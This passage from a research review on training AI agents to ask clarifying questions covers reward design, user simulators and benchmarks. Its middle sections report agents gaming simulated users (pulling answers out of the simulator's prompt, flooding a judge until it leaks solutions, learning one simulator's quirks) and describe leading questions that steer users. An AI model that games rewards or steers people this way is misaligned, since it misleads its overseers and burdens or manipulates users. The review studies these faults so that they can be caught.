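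CLARITI fixed only three more faults than GPT-5, so their success rates are effectively equal, but it asked 41% fewer questions. It did so partly by choosing better subjects, since 26.4% of its questions concerned error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. In one case where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, CLARITI asked none.

Even so, more than 60% of CLARITI's questions were ones the user could not usefully answer. Training made this share only slightly lower than GPT-5's, and the burden on users fell mostly because they had fewer questions to read.

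Without the answerability score in training, success fell by 12.4 percentage points, although the share of answerable questions fell by only about 3 points. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions clutter the text the coding agent has to work from. But GPT-5 Nano had almost the same share of answerable questions, asked twice as many questions and still fixed 29.6% of the faults. The answerability score may have improved the questions in ways that the measured share doesn't capture, or the training run without it may have gone badly for another reason.

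### Learning when to stop

An agent that always picks the most informative question still has to decide whether to ask it. CLARITI mostly avoids this problem by asking all its questions at once, while other designs handle it differently.

*SpeakRL*, the method in which a judge scores each clarifying question, also rewards the right output format. An output earns full marks for format only if it contains both private reasoning and a question to the user, which is in effect a flat bonus for asking. Even so, task success rose from 25.6% to 46.2% and conversations did not get longer. One likely reason is that the agent was trained at single decision points in prepared conversations, so it could not collect the bonus repeatedly within one conversation.

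*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to question users before an agent spends about half an hour researching a report. The model gets a higher reward when its question resembles something the user wants but hasn't said. It also gets a format score of 1 for asking one question at a time, 0.5 for two and 0 for more. After the first stage of training, the model repeated itself and asked irrelevant questions, so the researchers added penalties for both. Each conversation has a fixed number of turns, so the model never learns to stop when it has nothing useful left to ask.

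*CaRT*, by Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), directly trains an agent to decide when to stop by pairing conversations in which it should stop with ones in which it should continue. Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, use a related method and measure its effects in detail. Their "questioner" looks for the evidence needed to answer a difficult question, often over several searches. At one point in a search, they sample eight questions, continue the search from each, and train the model to prefer the questions that lead to the required evidence sooner. They also train it to prefer asking over stopping while evidence is missing.

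The table shows what the model learned from each kind of comparison on one set of 132 tasks. The percentages refer to individual decisions.

| Training | Stops when the evidence is complete | Asks when evidence is missing | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 96.4% | 6.3 |
| Comparing questions with each other | 98.7% | 86.0% | 2.5 |
| Comparing asking with stopping | 10.1% | 99.6% | 7.0 |
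| Both | 42.7% | about 94% | 4.2 |

An agent that needs three more questions and has an 86% chance of continuing each time would ask all three only 64% of the time. At 94%, it would do so 83% of the time. The model trained on both comparisons is therefore better at long searches, but it also keeps asking more than half the time when it already has all the information it needs. Levy and colleagues conclude that training teaches a model what to ask more readily than when to stop. A test that reports only the average number of questions would not show this, because the average combines tasks where the model stops too early with tasks where it continues too long.

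### Why a trained questioner can still repeat itself

Levy and colleagues also used their questioner in a customer-service agent, where it searched the company's records for information a less thorough agent might have asked the customer for. On retail tasks, success rose from about 13% to 34%, and the agent asked fewer questions and repeated itself less. On airline tasks, however, the share of its questions that closely repeated earlier ones rose from 42.1% before training to 49.7% after, though this difference could be due to chance. In another test, one version of the questioner used its last few searches to reword a question about a film director's birthplace, until it reached the limit of eight searches.

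No person had to answer these questions, but a similar habit would be tiresome for a user who did. Rewarding information gain would not necessarily remove it, because that gives a repeated question no reward without penalizing it. An agent that is stuck may also have no better question to learn from. Levy and colleagues met a form of this problem early in training, when the model learned by copying good decisions. They left out 24,538 points where evidence was missing but no sampled question was good enough to copy, so the model had no examples of what to do in those cases.

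A small penalty per question would discourage such repeats, and Li and colleagues used one of 0.03 per turn in part of their training on one dataset. The designer then has to choose the size of a penalty again, but it can be much smaller than an ordinary turn penalty because the information gain already separates useful questions from useless ones.

### Informative questions that are hard to answer

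Information gain measures how much an answer reveals, not how much work it takes to give. Suppose ten hotels are equally likely to be the right one. "Which of these ten is closest to the venue?" could identify the right hotel and earn 3.3 bits, while "Is 180 euros your limit?" might rule out half of them and earn 1 bit. The agent would earn more for the first question, even though the user would have to look up ten addresses to answer it.

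CLARITI's answerability score doesn't prevent this, because it checks only whether the information exists in the full report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" as an example of an answerable question. Answering it might take seconds for a user who already has such a script, but an hour for one who has to write it. A designer could subtract an effort term based on Sun and colleagues' effort classes, but would then have to decide how much of a user's time a bit of information is worth.

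### When nobody knows the right answer

These rewards all depend on information that is available in training but seldom in real use. Deng and colleagues' reward requires the customer's true goal, and Li and colleagues' requires the correct answer and a label for whether the request is ambiguous. CLARITI's scores require the complete report. Measuring gain toward a recorded goal also discourages leading questions, for the same reason that scoring the finished booking against that goal does.

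Designers can score a question without knowing the correct answer by measuring how much the question reduces the agent's uncertainty. *CLAIM* (2026) uses this approach to choose questions for training data. It groups a model's possible answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups, a quantity called entropy. It then chooses the question whose reply reduces entropy most.

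This measure can reward steering. Suppose a user needs a nearby hotel, and the agent puts the probability of this at 70%. It asks, "Is anywhere in the city all right?", and the user gives in and says yes, which lowers the agent's estimate to 10%. Entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.47 bits, so the question appears useful. But the gain measured against the user's original goal is −2.8 bits, because the agent has become more confident in the wrong answer.

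## What goes wrong when the user in training is simulated?

Most of the rewards described so far need a record of what the user wants. In training, that record is usually in the user simulator's prompt, and the agent can extract it by asking. The simulator also does not tire of answering, so the agent is not penalised for behaviour that would wear a person out. The table shows how four common traits of simulated users hide the faults of a hotel agent.

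| Trait of the simulated user | What the agent can do in training | What could happen with a person |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't tire or leave | Ask an eleventh question about the room | The user gives up and books alone |
| It answers questions no person could answer offhand | Ask how far each of ten hotels is from the venue | The user spends half an hour with a map, or guesses |
| It holds the solution | Propose one hotel after another until the simulator says yes | The user has to compare every hotel |
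| It tends to agree | Suggest a distant hotel and ask whether it will do | The user accepts, then regrets it |

A simulator that agrees too easily does the most damage when it also rates the conversation, or when its latest stated preference becomes the goal. The agent can then earn a reward by, for example, persuading the simulator to accept a distant hotel. A simulator can also be too rigid. If it repeats the details in its prompt however the agent words the question, leading questions look harmless because they never change its answers.

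### How much easier are simulated users?

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, ran one agent, GPT-5.5, on the customer-service cases in the τ-bench benchmark and changed only who played the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and 82.4–84.4% of the time with three leading language models. Two small models without special training for the role were harder customers than real people, and the agent succeeded only about 48% of the time with them.

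Simulated users say too much too soon. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared real conversations with ones where a language model played the user. Real people gave 56% of the details of their request in the first message, while two prompted models gave 70–77%. People also used a median of 34 words per detail, while the six prompted models tested used 77–190.

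A simulated user can distort what an agent learns about asking questions in two ways. If the simulator volunteers most of the details, the agent has little reason to ask and gets little practice at finding out what a terse user has left unsaid. If the simulator answers every question fully and correctly, questions seem more useful than they would be with a person who forgets, misunderstands or doesn't know the answer.

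*ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. This training pulls models toward one agreeable manner, which they keep when prompted to act as a user. The paper argues that prompts alone can't fix this, especially for less desirable human behavior such as impatience.

### Getting the answer out of the simulator

Suppose the simulator's prompt names the hotel that the checker will accept. An agent can search for hotels and compare them itself, which succeeds half the time, or list them and ask, "Which of these would you book?", which always succeeds because the answer is in the simulator's prompt. If the agent searches and compares in four of eight attempts and asks in the other four, two of the first four succeed and all of the second four do. As in the earlier GRPO example, each success gets +0.58 and each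 failure −1.73. The attempts without a question average −0.58 and those with one average +0.58, so training favours asking. A penalty of 0.05 per question would hardly matter against a 50-percentage-point gain in success rate. A real user who hasn't compared the hotels would have to guess or do the comparison that the agent should have done.

Yao and colleagues found that agents learned to exploit the simulated user in Turtle-Gym, where the agent has to explain the twist behind a short story. In one story, the twist is that the main character is a programmer and the "pile of excrement" is old code that is hard to maintain. During training, the model Qwen3-8B both played the user and scored the agent's explanations against a list of the twist's main parts. Agents learned to submit long answers repeatedly, which led Qwen3-8B to mistakenly reveal parts of the solution or give credit for things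 the agent hadn't clearly said.

The researchers tested the trained agents with a different model, GPT-4o, as user and judge, and divided each agent's test reward by its training reward. The ratio was 0.154 for the agent trained with UserRL and 0.575 for the one trained with BAO, which penalizes submitting answers on consecutive turns. The training rewards in the table are derived from these ratios and the test scores.

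| Agent (4 billion parameters) | Training reward, approximate | Test score | Share of moves that were submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 0.39 | 0.059 | 76% |
| BAO | 0.20 | 0.113 | 29% |

The UserRL agent earned about twice the other agent's reward in training but about half its score in testing, so a designer who chose by training reward would have picked the worse agent. GPT-4o may be a stricter judge, which would lower both ratios but wouldn't explain why one fell so much further. Yao and colleagues measured answer length and scores but didn't count leaks, so it's unclear how much of the extra reward came from leaked solutions and how much from undeserved credit.

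In this game the exploit would also burden a person, who would have to read and check every long guess. The penalties seem to be mainly what prevented it. An agent trained with them but without BAO's special example conversations scored 0.115 in testing, as well as the full method did, and 34% of its moves were submissions.

### Training with a simulator that accepts mistakes

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, May 2026) examines the same problem in longer collaborations. Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to edit documents and to tutor a student in mathematics. They report that ordinary prompted simulators accepted wrong work and gave away the correct answer too early, which let the agent exploit the simulator instead of solving the task. The reward came only at the end and measured how closely the wording of the edited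 document matched the target, or whether the final answer to the mathematics problem was right.

To fix this, they trained the simulator too, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the user's side of 1,860 mathematics conversations and 16,028 editing conversations so that it would object to poor work and ask for clarification. The table compares agents trained in different ways. The amount of text is the average number of tokens generated, in thousands.

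| Training | Document score | Text, documents | Mathematics accuracy | Text, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 2.47 | 82.3% | 1.76 |
| On fixed past conversations | 33.8 | 3.09 | 85.0% | 1.63 |
| With an ordinary simulator | 26.1 | 4.00 | 89.3% | 1.97 |
| With the fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 2.27 | 91.5% | 1.86 |

On document tasks, training with the ordinary simulator lowered the agent's score by 6 points and increased the amount of text it produced by 62% compared with the untrained model. The agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored slightly above the untrained model and produced 43% less text than the agent trained with the ordinary simulator. The mathematics result is weaker because the fine-tuned simulator's 2.2-point advantage over the ordinary one is smaller than the variation between training runs.

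Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuned simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but they trained it on conversations in which a larger language model played the user. The experiment therefore shows that a better simulator can help, but not that human data made it better. The simulator is also still given the correct answer on every turn. As for burden, the shorter text probably means less to read, but the study didn't measure how many questions the agent asked or how hard they were.

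The paper also gives a mathematical limit on how far a simulator can mislead a designer. Let J_real and J_sim be the total reward an agent can expect with real and simulated users, H the number of turns, R_max the largest reward possible on one turn, and δ_i the difference between the probabilities of real and simulated replies on turn i, with turns numbered from 0. Then:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) · δ_i

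If δ is the same on every turn, the sum is 15δ for a five-turn conversation and 55δ for a ten-turn one. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the possible error because an unrealistic reply early on affects every later turn. These sums are ceilings, and the actual error may be far smaller. They assume that every turn can carry a reward. When only the last turn does, as in the paper's experiments, the ceiling grows in proportion to the length. An effort term that penalizes the agent on every turn could therefore have a larger error in long conversations than a single check for success.

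### Learning one user's habits

An agent can exploit a simulator even when there is no judge to confuse. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks such as booking business travel, where a program compares the final state of a database with the correct one. They gave the simulated user a goal but removed tool names, internal identifiers and other clues to the procedure from its instructions.

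In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model was trained twice with the same simulator, DeepSeek-V3.2. The only difference was the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's replies are. The agent trained with a highly predictable simulated user (temperature 0.1) earned more reward and learned faster than the agent trained with a more varied one (temperature 1.0).

Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 playing the user. On retail tasks, the agent trained with the predictable user improved until about step 600 or 700 and then got sharply worse. The other agent held steady or kept improving and eventually overtook it. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in the test, the first agent's scores stayed high throughout.

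The researchers attribute these results to the agent learning phrasings that reliably drew hints or favourable replies from one model. A predictable user may also be easier to deal with, which would account for the higher training reward but not for the later decline with GPT-4.1. The test still used a simulated user and measured only task success, so it can't show whether either agent would have been less tiresome for a person. It does give designers an easily checked warning sign, because success that keeps rising with the training simulator while falling with another suggests exploitation.

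### Simulators trained on human conversations

Raising the temperature makes a simulator's replies more varied without making them more human. Gul and colleagues instead trained a simulator, UserLM-2.0, on the user's side of real conversations with chatbots, then improved it by reinforcement learning. Its reward is:

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

The simulator scores 0 for quality if it copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Its coverage score is the share of the request's details that it conveys. It scores 1 for naturalness if a detector classifies its messages as a real person's, and its termination score depends on whether it ends the conversation at the right time.

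The simulator can also exploit its own reward. When the researchers trained the detector only once, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. They therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the details, ended properly, and passed both the quality check and at least one of three detectors. 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. UserLM-2.0's rate fell from 91% for requests with one detail to 13% for requests with seven, so it is least reliable on the complicated requests for which an agent most needs to ask questions.

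An agent that practised with UserLM-2.0 would have to draw out more of the request than with a prompted model, which should help it learn which questions are worth asking. Gul and colleagues did not train an agent this way, and their simulator handles only chat, without tools. It is also designed to stay until it has conveyed every detail, with a termination score that subtracts 0.2 if it leaves earlier. The researchers took those details from what real users had eventually said, so if a user got fed up and left before mentioning a price limit, the data would not include that limit.

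Phan and colleagues did train agents with their simulator, which is also called MIMESIS. They trained the simulator on human conversations and on people's reports of why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They then trained it to display 13 kinds of difficult behaviour in customer-support cases, including hiding its criteria, gradually changing its requirements and not cooperating with clarifying questions. They reduced its reward when it described such behaviour instead of displaying it. On a test of how closely simulators follow the course of real conversations, it scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the best of the other models.

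In the UserRL gyms, the researchers trained one agent with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both with nine other simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Adding coaching raised its average to 31.1. After each conversation, another model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message and wrote a note on how the agent's reply could have been better. Training then gave more weight to the words in the reply that the note made more likely.

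Both changes could plausibly reduce burden. A needless question to an uncooperative user wastes a turn, and a private thought such as "I already told you that" could become a note to avoid repetition. But the results are only task scores. In TravelGym, one of the suite's gyms, the agent also earns a reward for each preference it draws out, so a higher score there could come from asking more questions.

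Zhou and colleagues worked on a larger scale, using 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, and started from a model not yet trained to be a helpful assistant. In a test with agents that use tools, their simulator's reactions to the agent scored 93.2 for resemblance to human behaviour, almost the same as real users (93.5). Realistic reactions matter for burden because training with a simulated user who never objects to a tiresome agent does not teach the agent to be less tiresome. However, this score does not measure how an agent would behave after training with the simulator.

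### Limits on what the user knows and tolerates

Designers can also limit what a simulated user knows. LOGIGEN's simulated users never see the procedure, so they can't give it away. Deng and colleagues' stricter customer and the users in UserVille, both described earlier, also withhold some answers.

Such limits reduce effort shifting by removing the reward for it. If the simulated user can't say which of ten hotels is closest to the venue, the agent has to measure the distances itself. But the limits must match what people know. A simulator given only the written request may fail to answer a question that any traveller could, such as whether they are bringing a child, and so discourage the agent from asking it. The agent may still ask useless questions after training if nothing penalises them, so UserVille also needs its effort penalties.

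A user's limited patience can act as a penalty on each question even when the reward depends only on success. Suppose the user has a fixed chance of leaving after each question, and the task fails if they leave. The table applies this to the earlier hotel example.

| Questions asked | Success if nobody leaves | 2% leave after each question | 5% leave after each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
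| 1 | 90.0% | 88.2% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 90.3% | 84.8% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 89.4% | 81.5% |

The best number of questions falls from three to two and then to one, without any turn penalty. The designer no longer has to choose how many points of success to deduct per turn, but does have to know how often real users leave, which a company with a working product could measure. The method also discourages shifting effort onto users only if the chance of leaving depends on how hard each question is.

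Modelling when users lose patience and leave also misses the burden on those who stay. An employee who has to use the company's booking agent can't leave, so an agent trained on a simulation of that employee's behaviour would learn that its questions don't bother users. Pranav M R and colleagues simulated users who could lose patience, but they measured only the missing details their assistant recovered, not the burden of its questions.

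### Do people prefer the resulting assistants?

In another study from May 2026, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues tested how the simulator used in training affects real users. They trained copies of one small assistant in the same way but with different simulated users. Language models that were given the user's aim scored each conversation, and those scores were the reward.

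Three of the simulators were a language model instructed to act as a user. The fourth was the same model fine-tuned on what people had written to chatbots. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one, first on WildBench, a set of real requests where other language models judge the responses, and then with people.

| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
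|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, after a real first message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Prompted, with a persona | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In the human study, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement, and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator did not detectably differ from the untrained one (the 95% confidence interval for its win rate was 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained assistant, and it beat the one trained with the prompted simulator 57.3% of the time.

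A designer who tested only with the prompted simulator could have missed this. With that simulator as the user, the training judges gave the assistant trained on it 88.5 out of 100, up from 68.5 before training. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the same assistant scored only 72.9. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the prompted simulator and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one, so it did as well with a cooperative user and much better with a realistic one.

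Using a larger model for the simulator did not make up for a lack of human data. The prompted simulator with personas brought no statistically significant gain when it used a stronger model of up to 32 billion parameters. But increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's WildBench win rate against its untrained version from 67.9% to 75.0%.

This is the best evidence that a more realistic simulator produces an assistant people like better, but how much people like a reply is only loosely related to the effort it takes to get one. Participants had to continue for at least five turns, so an assistant that could have finished in two got no credit for it. The comparison also didn't measure participants' time or the number of questions. One persona told the simulated user to be impatient and expect fast answers, but it was part of a mixture,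 so its effect is unknown. Some participants found the winning assistant's replies too long when they wanted something brief.

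## How can a trained agent be tested for burdening or steering people?

People's preferences are a poor measure of how much effort an agent requires of them, so a test for burden needs another standard for when a question is worth asking. OpenAI (2025) publishes one in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. It should first look for missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. "Trivial questions may waste the user's time and cognitive resources", so it is often better to state an assumption that the user can correct.

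Two of the document's examples together make a small test that catches both agents that always ask questions and agents that never do. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another one. Asking "Which Rochester?" breaks the guideline. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, the assistant should ask what the user has in mind, because a generic card would be of little use.

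This guideline has the lowest level of authority in the document, so context alone can override it. A stricter rule, which neither developers nor users can override, requires agents to act within a scope agreed with the user. The scope should settle the most important uncertainties and avoid unnecessary exchanges. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything. In its example of a business trip to London, the assistant asks for corrections only once before booking, but the user has to check a list of six points, including a budget of $4,000.

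The document's rules on steering forbid the assistant to pursue goals covertly or to withhold facts that would materially change the user's understanding. The booking assistant that raised doubts about the weather after a hidden error would have broken at least the second rule. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the aim as avoiding "steering users with an agenda". But training can reinforce a leading question even if the agent has no agenda, so a test has to measure how the question affects users' answers.

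OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarize updates to the Model Spec from December 2025 and August 2026. Neither summary mentions a change to the guidance on questions, though both updates included unspecified small edits. The notes also show OpenAI treating needless exchanges as a fault to fix. A March 2026 update reduced teaser phrases such as "If you want…", and OpenAI advertised GPT-5.4 as delivering results "with less back and forth". OpenAI gave no figures for either claim.

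*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. The Spec's guideline on questions doesn't specify how much of a user's time is worth taking to avoid a wrong assumption, so anyone testing for burden has to decide that separately.

### Removing information on purpose

One way to test whether an agent asks when it should is to delete something from a complete task. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with long tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of many online tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of real software faults.

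A language model first marks the pieces of information in each task that could be removed. These concern the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the background. It gives each piece a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how badly a wrong value would damage the result (criticality), and another for how easily an agent could work out the right value (guessability). Pieces are then ranked by:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

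For example, in one task the agent must calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The shortened version includes the names of both files and the new spreadsheet's columns, but not what to calculate.

The researchers then ran agents on each shortened task to see whether the missing information mattered. They called a task outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if every run succeeded. They discarded cases where the deletion had created a different but valid task, such as "find all users" in place of "find all users aged 18–34". The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign tasks. The benign tasks are needed to measure burden, because agents can complete them without asking anything.

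A simulated user has the complete task and answers the agent's questions about the missing parts. To succeed, the agent must still pass the original task's checks. The table shows the results on MCP-Atlas for five models from late 2025. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs succeeds.

| Model | Runs with a question | Success when it couldn't ask | Success when it could ask | Gain per question |
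|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

The last column shows the gain in success, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 runs and gained 32 points, or 0.17 per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points, but less than half as many per question.

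Gain per question is a poor target on its own because it favours agents that rarely ask. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained less than 5 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked the most, in 81% of runs, and was the only model to make up for the missing information, with its success rate rising from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and stayed at 79%.

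The measure is also an average, so it can hide how little the last few questions add. Pu and colleagues reran Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas with different descriptions of the user and measured the gain in the share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive, not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 points |
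| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The average gain per question falls from about 0.13 points in the first row to just under 0.10 in the last. But the 62 extra questions in the second row added 6.6 points, or 0.11 each, while the next 80 added only 2.3 points, or 0.03 each. A designer deciding whether an agent asks too much needs the gain per added question rather than the average. The agent also responds to what it is told about the user's time, so a test should specify what the agent is told.

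### What the flags for over-asking catch

Another language model reads each run that contains a question and looks for specific faults. Three of its flags concern over-asking:

| Flag | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Redundant | The agent repeats a question or asks for something it already knows |
| Unnecessary | The agent asks for something the request states |
| Excessive cost | The agent asks at least three questions and gains little from them |

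The third flag can't apply to an agent that asks one or two very time-consuming questions. Pu and colleagues have a separate flag for effort shifting, which is asking about something the agent could have found by exploring, but they count it as poor targeting rather than over-asking. Their total for over-asking therefore leaves out much of the work an agent hands to its user.

Among runs in which the agent asked questions, the judge found over-asking in 38% of GPT-5.2's, 22% of Sonnet 4.5's, 15% of Opus 4.5's, 12% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The order was almost reversed for under-asking, from 31% for Gemini 3 Flash to 21% for GPT-5.2. These figures understate under-asking because they exclude runs in which the agent asked nothing.

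The most common complaint was that agents put several questions into one message, which isn't obviously a fault. OpenAI's London example does something similar on purpose, to avoid interrupting the user six times. It would be better to time people answering the questions together and separately than to apply a general rule.

LHAW probably makes agents look readier to ask than they would be in ordinary use, because their instructions warned them that the task "may be missing critical information" and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Results also depend on how the information is removed. In a separate trial, Gemini 3 Flash had a success rate of 29.6% when a detail was deleted and 19.2% when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap more easily than a vague phrase, which leads them to guess confidently. Real users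 often write vaguely, so a test should include vague phrases as well as gaps.

The benchmark can't detect steering, because its simulated user reports the missing value however the agent words the question.

### Satisfied users who checked less

Even well-chosen questions can have a drawback that counting questions or surveying user satisfaction would miss. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, a flat or a hotel in New York. Half received an answer immediately. The other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, then received an answer that followed their choices.

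Each person worked through three scenarios with written requirements. In each scenario, one answer met all the requirements and the other two each broke one. For example, one scenario required a smart lock to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the person wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A person who chose to install it themselves might then get a plan that followed this preference but missed the deadline, because it used a bracket that took two weeks to arrive.

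The researchers assembled the answers from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance and chose which answers would contain an error, so asking questions could not affect the answers' accuracy. All the differences in this table are statistically significant.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
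| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The effects were small to medium, at 0.54 standard deviations for reading time, 0.42 for deciding time and 0.38 for the share of all answers accepted, which rose from 46% to 60%. People who answered questions also felt that the assistant understood them better, but they did not report trusting it significantly more.

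People could tell correct answers from wrong ones about equally well with and without the questions. They accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than wrong ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them. But the questions made them more likely to accept correct and wrong answers alike. Part of that increase is a real benefit, as people had less reason to ask for changes, and requests based on personal preference fell from 19% of answers to 11%.

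Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the questions improve the answers. If people accept 52% of wrong answers instead of 39%, the questions must reduce wrong answers by a quarter to keep the number of accepted errors the same (39/52 = 0.75). Good questions about a vague request could easily achieve that, but questions about details that don't affect the result could not.

The effect was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted an answer unchanged when the error concerned one of those topics, compared with 43% when it concerned the remaining topic. They named the error in 23% and 37% of cases respectively. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people regard a topic as settled once they have discussed it and seen their choice reflected in the answer. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect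 of getting a personalized answer, because the two always came together. People may also have read faster because the questions had already introduced the options.

The evidence that people missed more errors is weaker than the evidence that they accepted more wrong answers. The two differ because someone could ask for a change to one part of an answer and leave the faulty part alone. After questions, people left the faulty paragraph unchanged 66% of the time, compared with 57% without questions, and 30% named the error, compared with 38%. Both differences could be due to chance. The decisions had no real consequences, so people might check a real lease more carefully.

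Even so, the experiment suggests that satisfaction ratings can mislead. Participants rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort, so a survey alone would have indicated a clear success. An agent trained on such ratings could learn to ask questions that make people feel understood, whether or not the answers improve its work. Time alone can also mislead. People in CollabLLM's user study finished sooner and were more satisfied, but part of the time saved could have come from less careful checking.

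### A test plan

The following plan is for the hotel agent, but it would suit other agents whose tasks have a checkable result. Some steps repeat earlier research, and others are proposals that none of the studies described so far has tried in this form.

1. Record the original goal before the agent says anything. For a simulated user, write down the nights, the price limit, the walking distance and how the user would trade one against another. Pu and colleagues do the equivalent by keeping the complete task. With real people, a short form could ask for the same details before the conversation, and the agent would not see the answers. The form is a proposal, and it has a drawback, since filling it in may make people's requests clearer than usual.

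2. Give the agent three versions of each request. One is complete, one lacks a detail the agent can look up, and one lacks a detail only the user knows. The agent should ask nothing in the first two cases and should ask in the third. Published tests contain all three kinds, though seldom for the same task. Don't warn the agent that something may be missing, and weight the results by how common each kind is in real use. If 80% of requests are complete and the agent asks a question in 10% of those, it interrupts 8 users in every 100 for nothing.

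3. Score each booking against both the original goal and the request as it stood at the end. In the earlier hotel example, the leading question lowered the first score and raised the second. Some people change their minds for good reasons, so compare the gap with that of an agent limited to fixed, neutral questions. The experiments on recommender systems made a similar comparison between initial and current tastes. Applying it to an agent's questions is a proposal.

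4. Time everything the user does. Start the clock at the first message and stop it when the user has a booking that meets the original goal. Include time spent answering, looking things up, checking the result and repairing it. Zheng and colleagues timed the checking, and others have timed whole conversations. Adding the repair of errors that people discover only later is a proposal.

5. Plant errors in some of the finished bookings. Without them, a careless user looks like an efficient one. Follow Zheng and colleagues in breaking one stated requirement at a time, sometimes on a topic the agent asked about and sometimes on another. Avoid errors that are too hard to find. In their pilot study, 6 of 21 people spotted a broken requirement, but only 1 spotted a factual error.

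Their results show how steps 4 and 5 fit together. People who answered questions spent 46 seconds less on each answer. If the two questions took 20 seconds to answer, the net saving was 26 seconds. Suppose 10% of bookings are wrong, with or without questions. The share of all bookings that are wrong and accepted then rises from 3.9% to 5.2%. If each error takes an hour to fix, the extra errors add an average of 47 seconds per booking, which is more than the saving, so the questions waste the user's time overall. The questions break even if a fix takes about 34 minutes. This calculation is an illustration, and questions that reduced errors would save more time.

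6. Replace the agent's questions with neutral ones and compare the answers. Collect the questions it asks, have someone rewrite each without hints or recommended options, and show each user one version at random. The measure is:

   shift = share choosing the easier task with the agent's wording − share choosing it with the neutral wording

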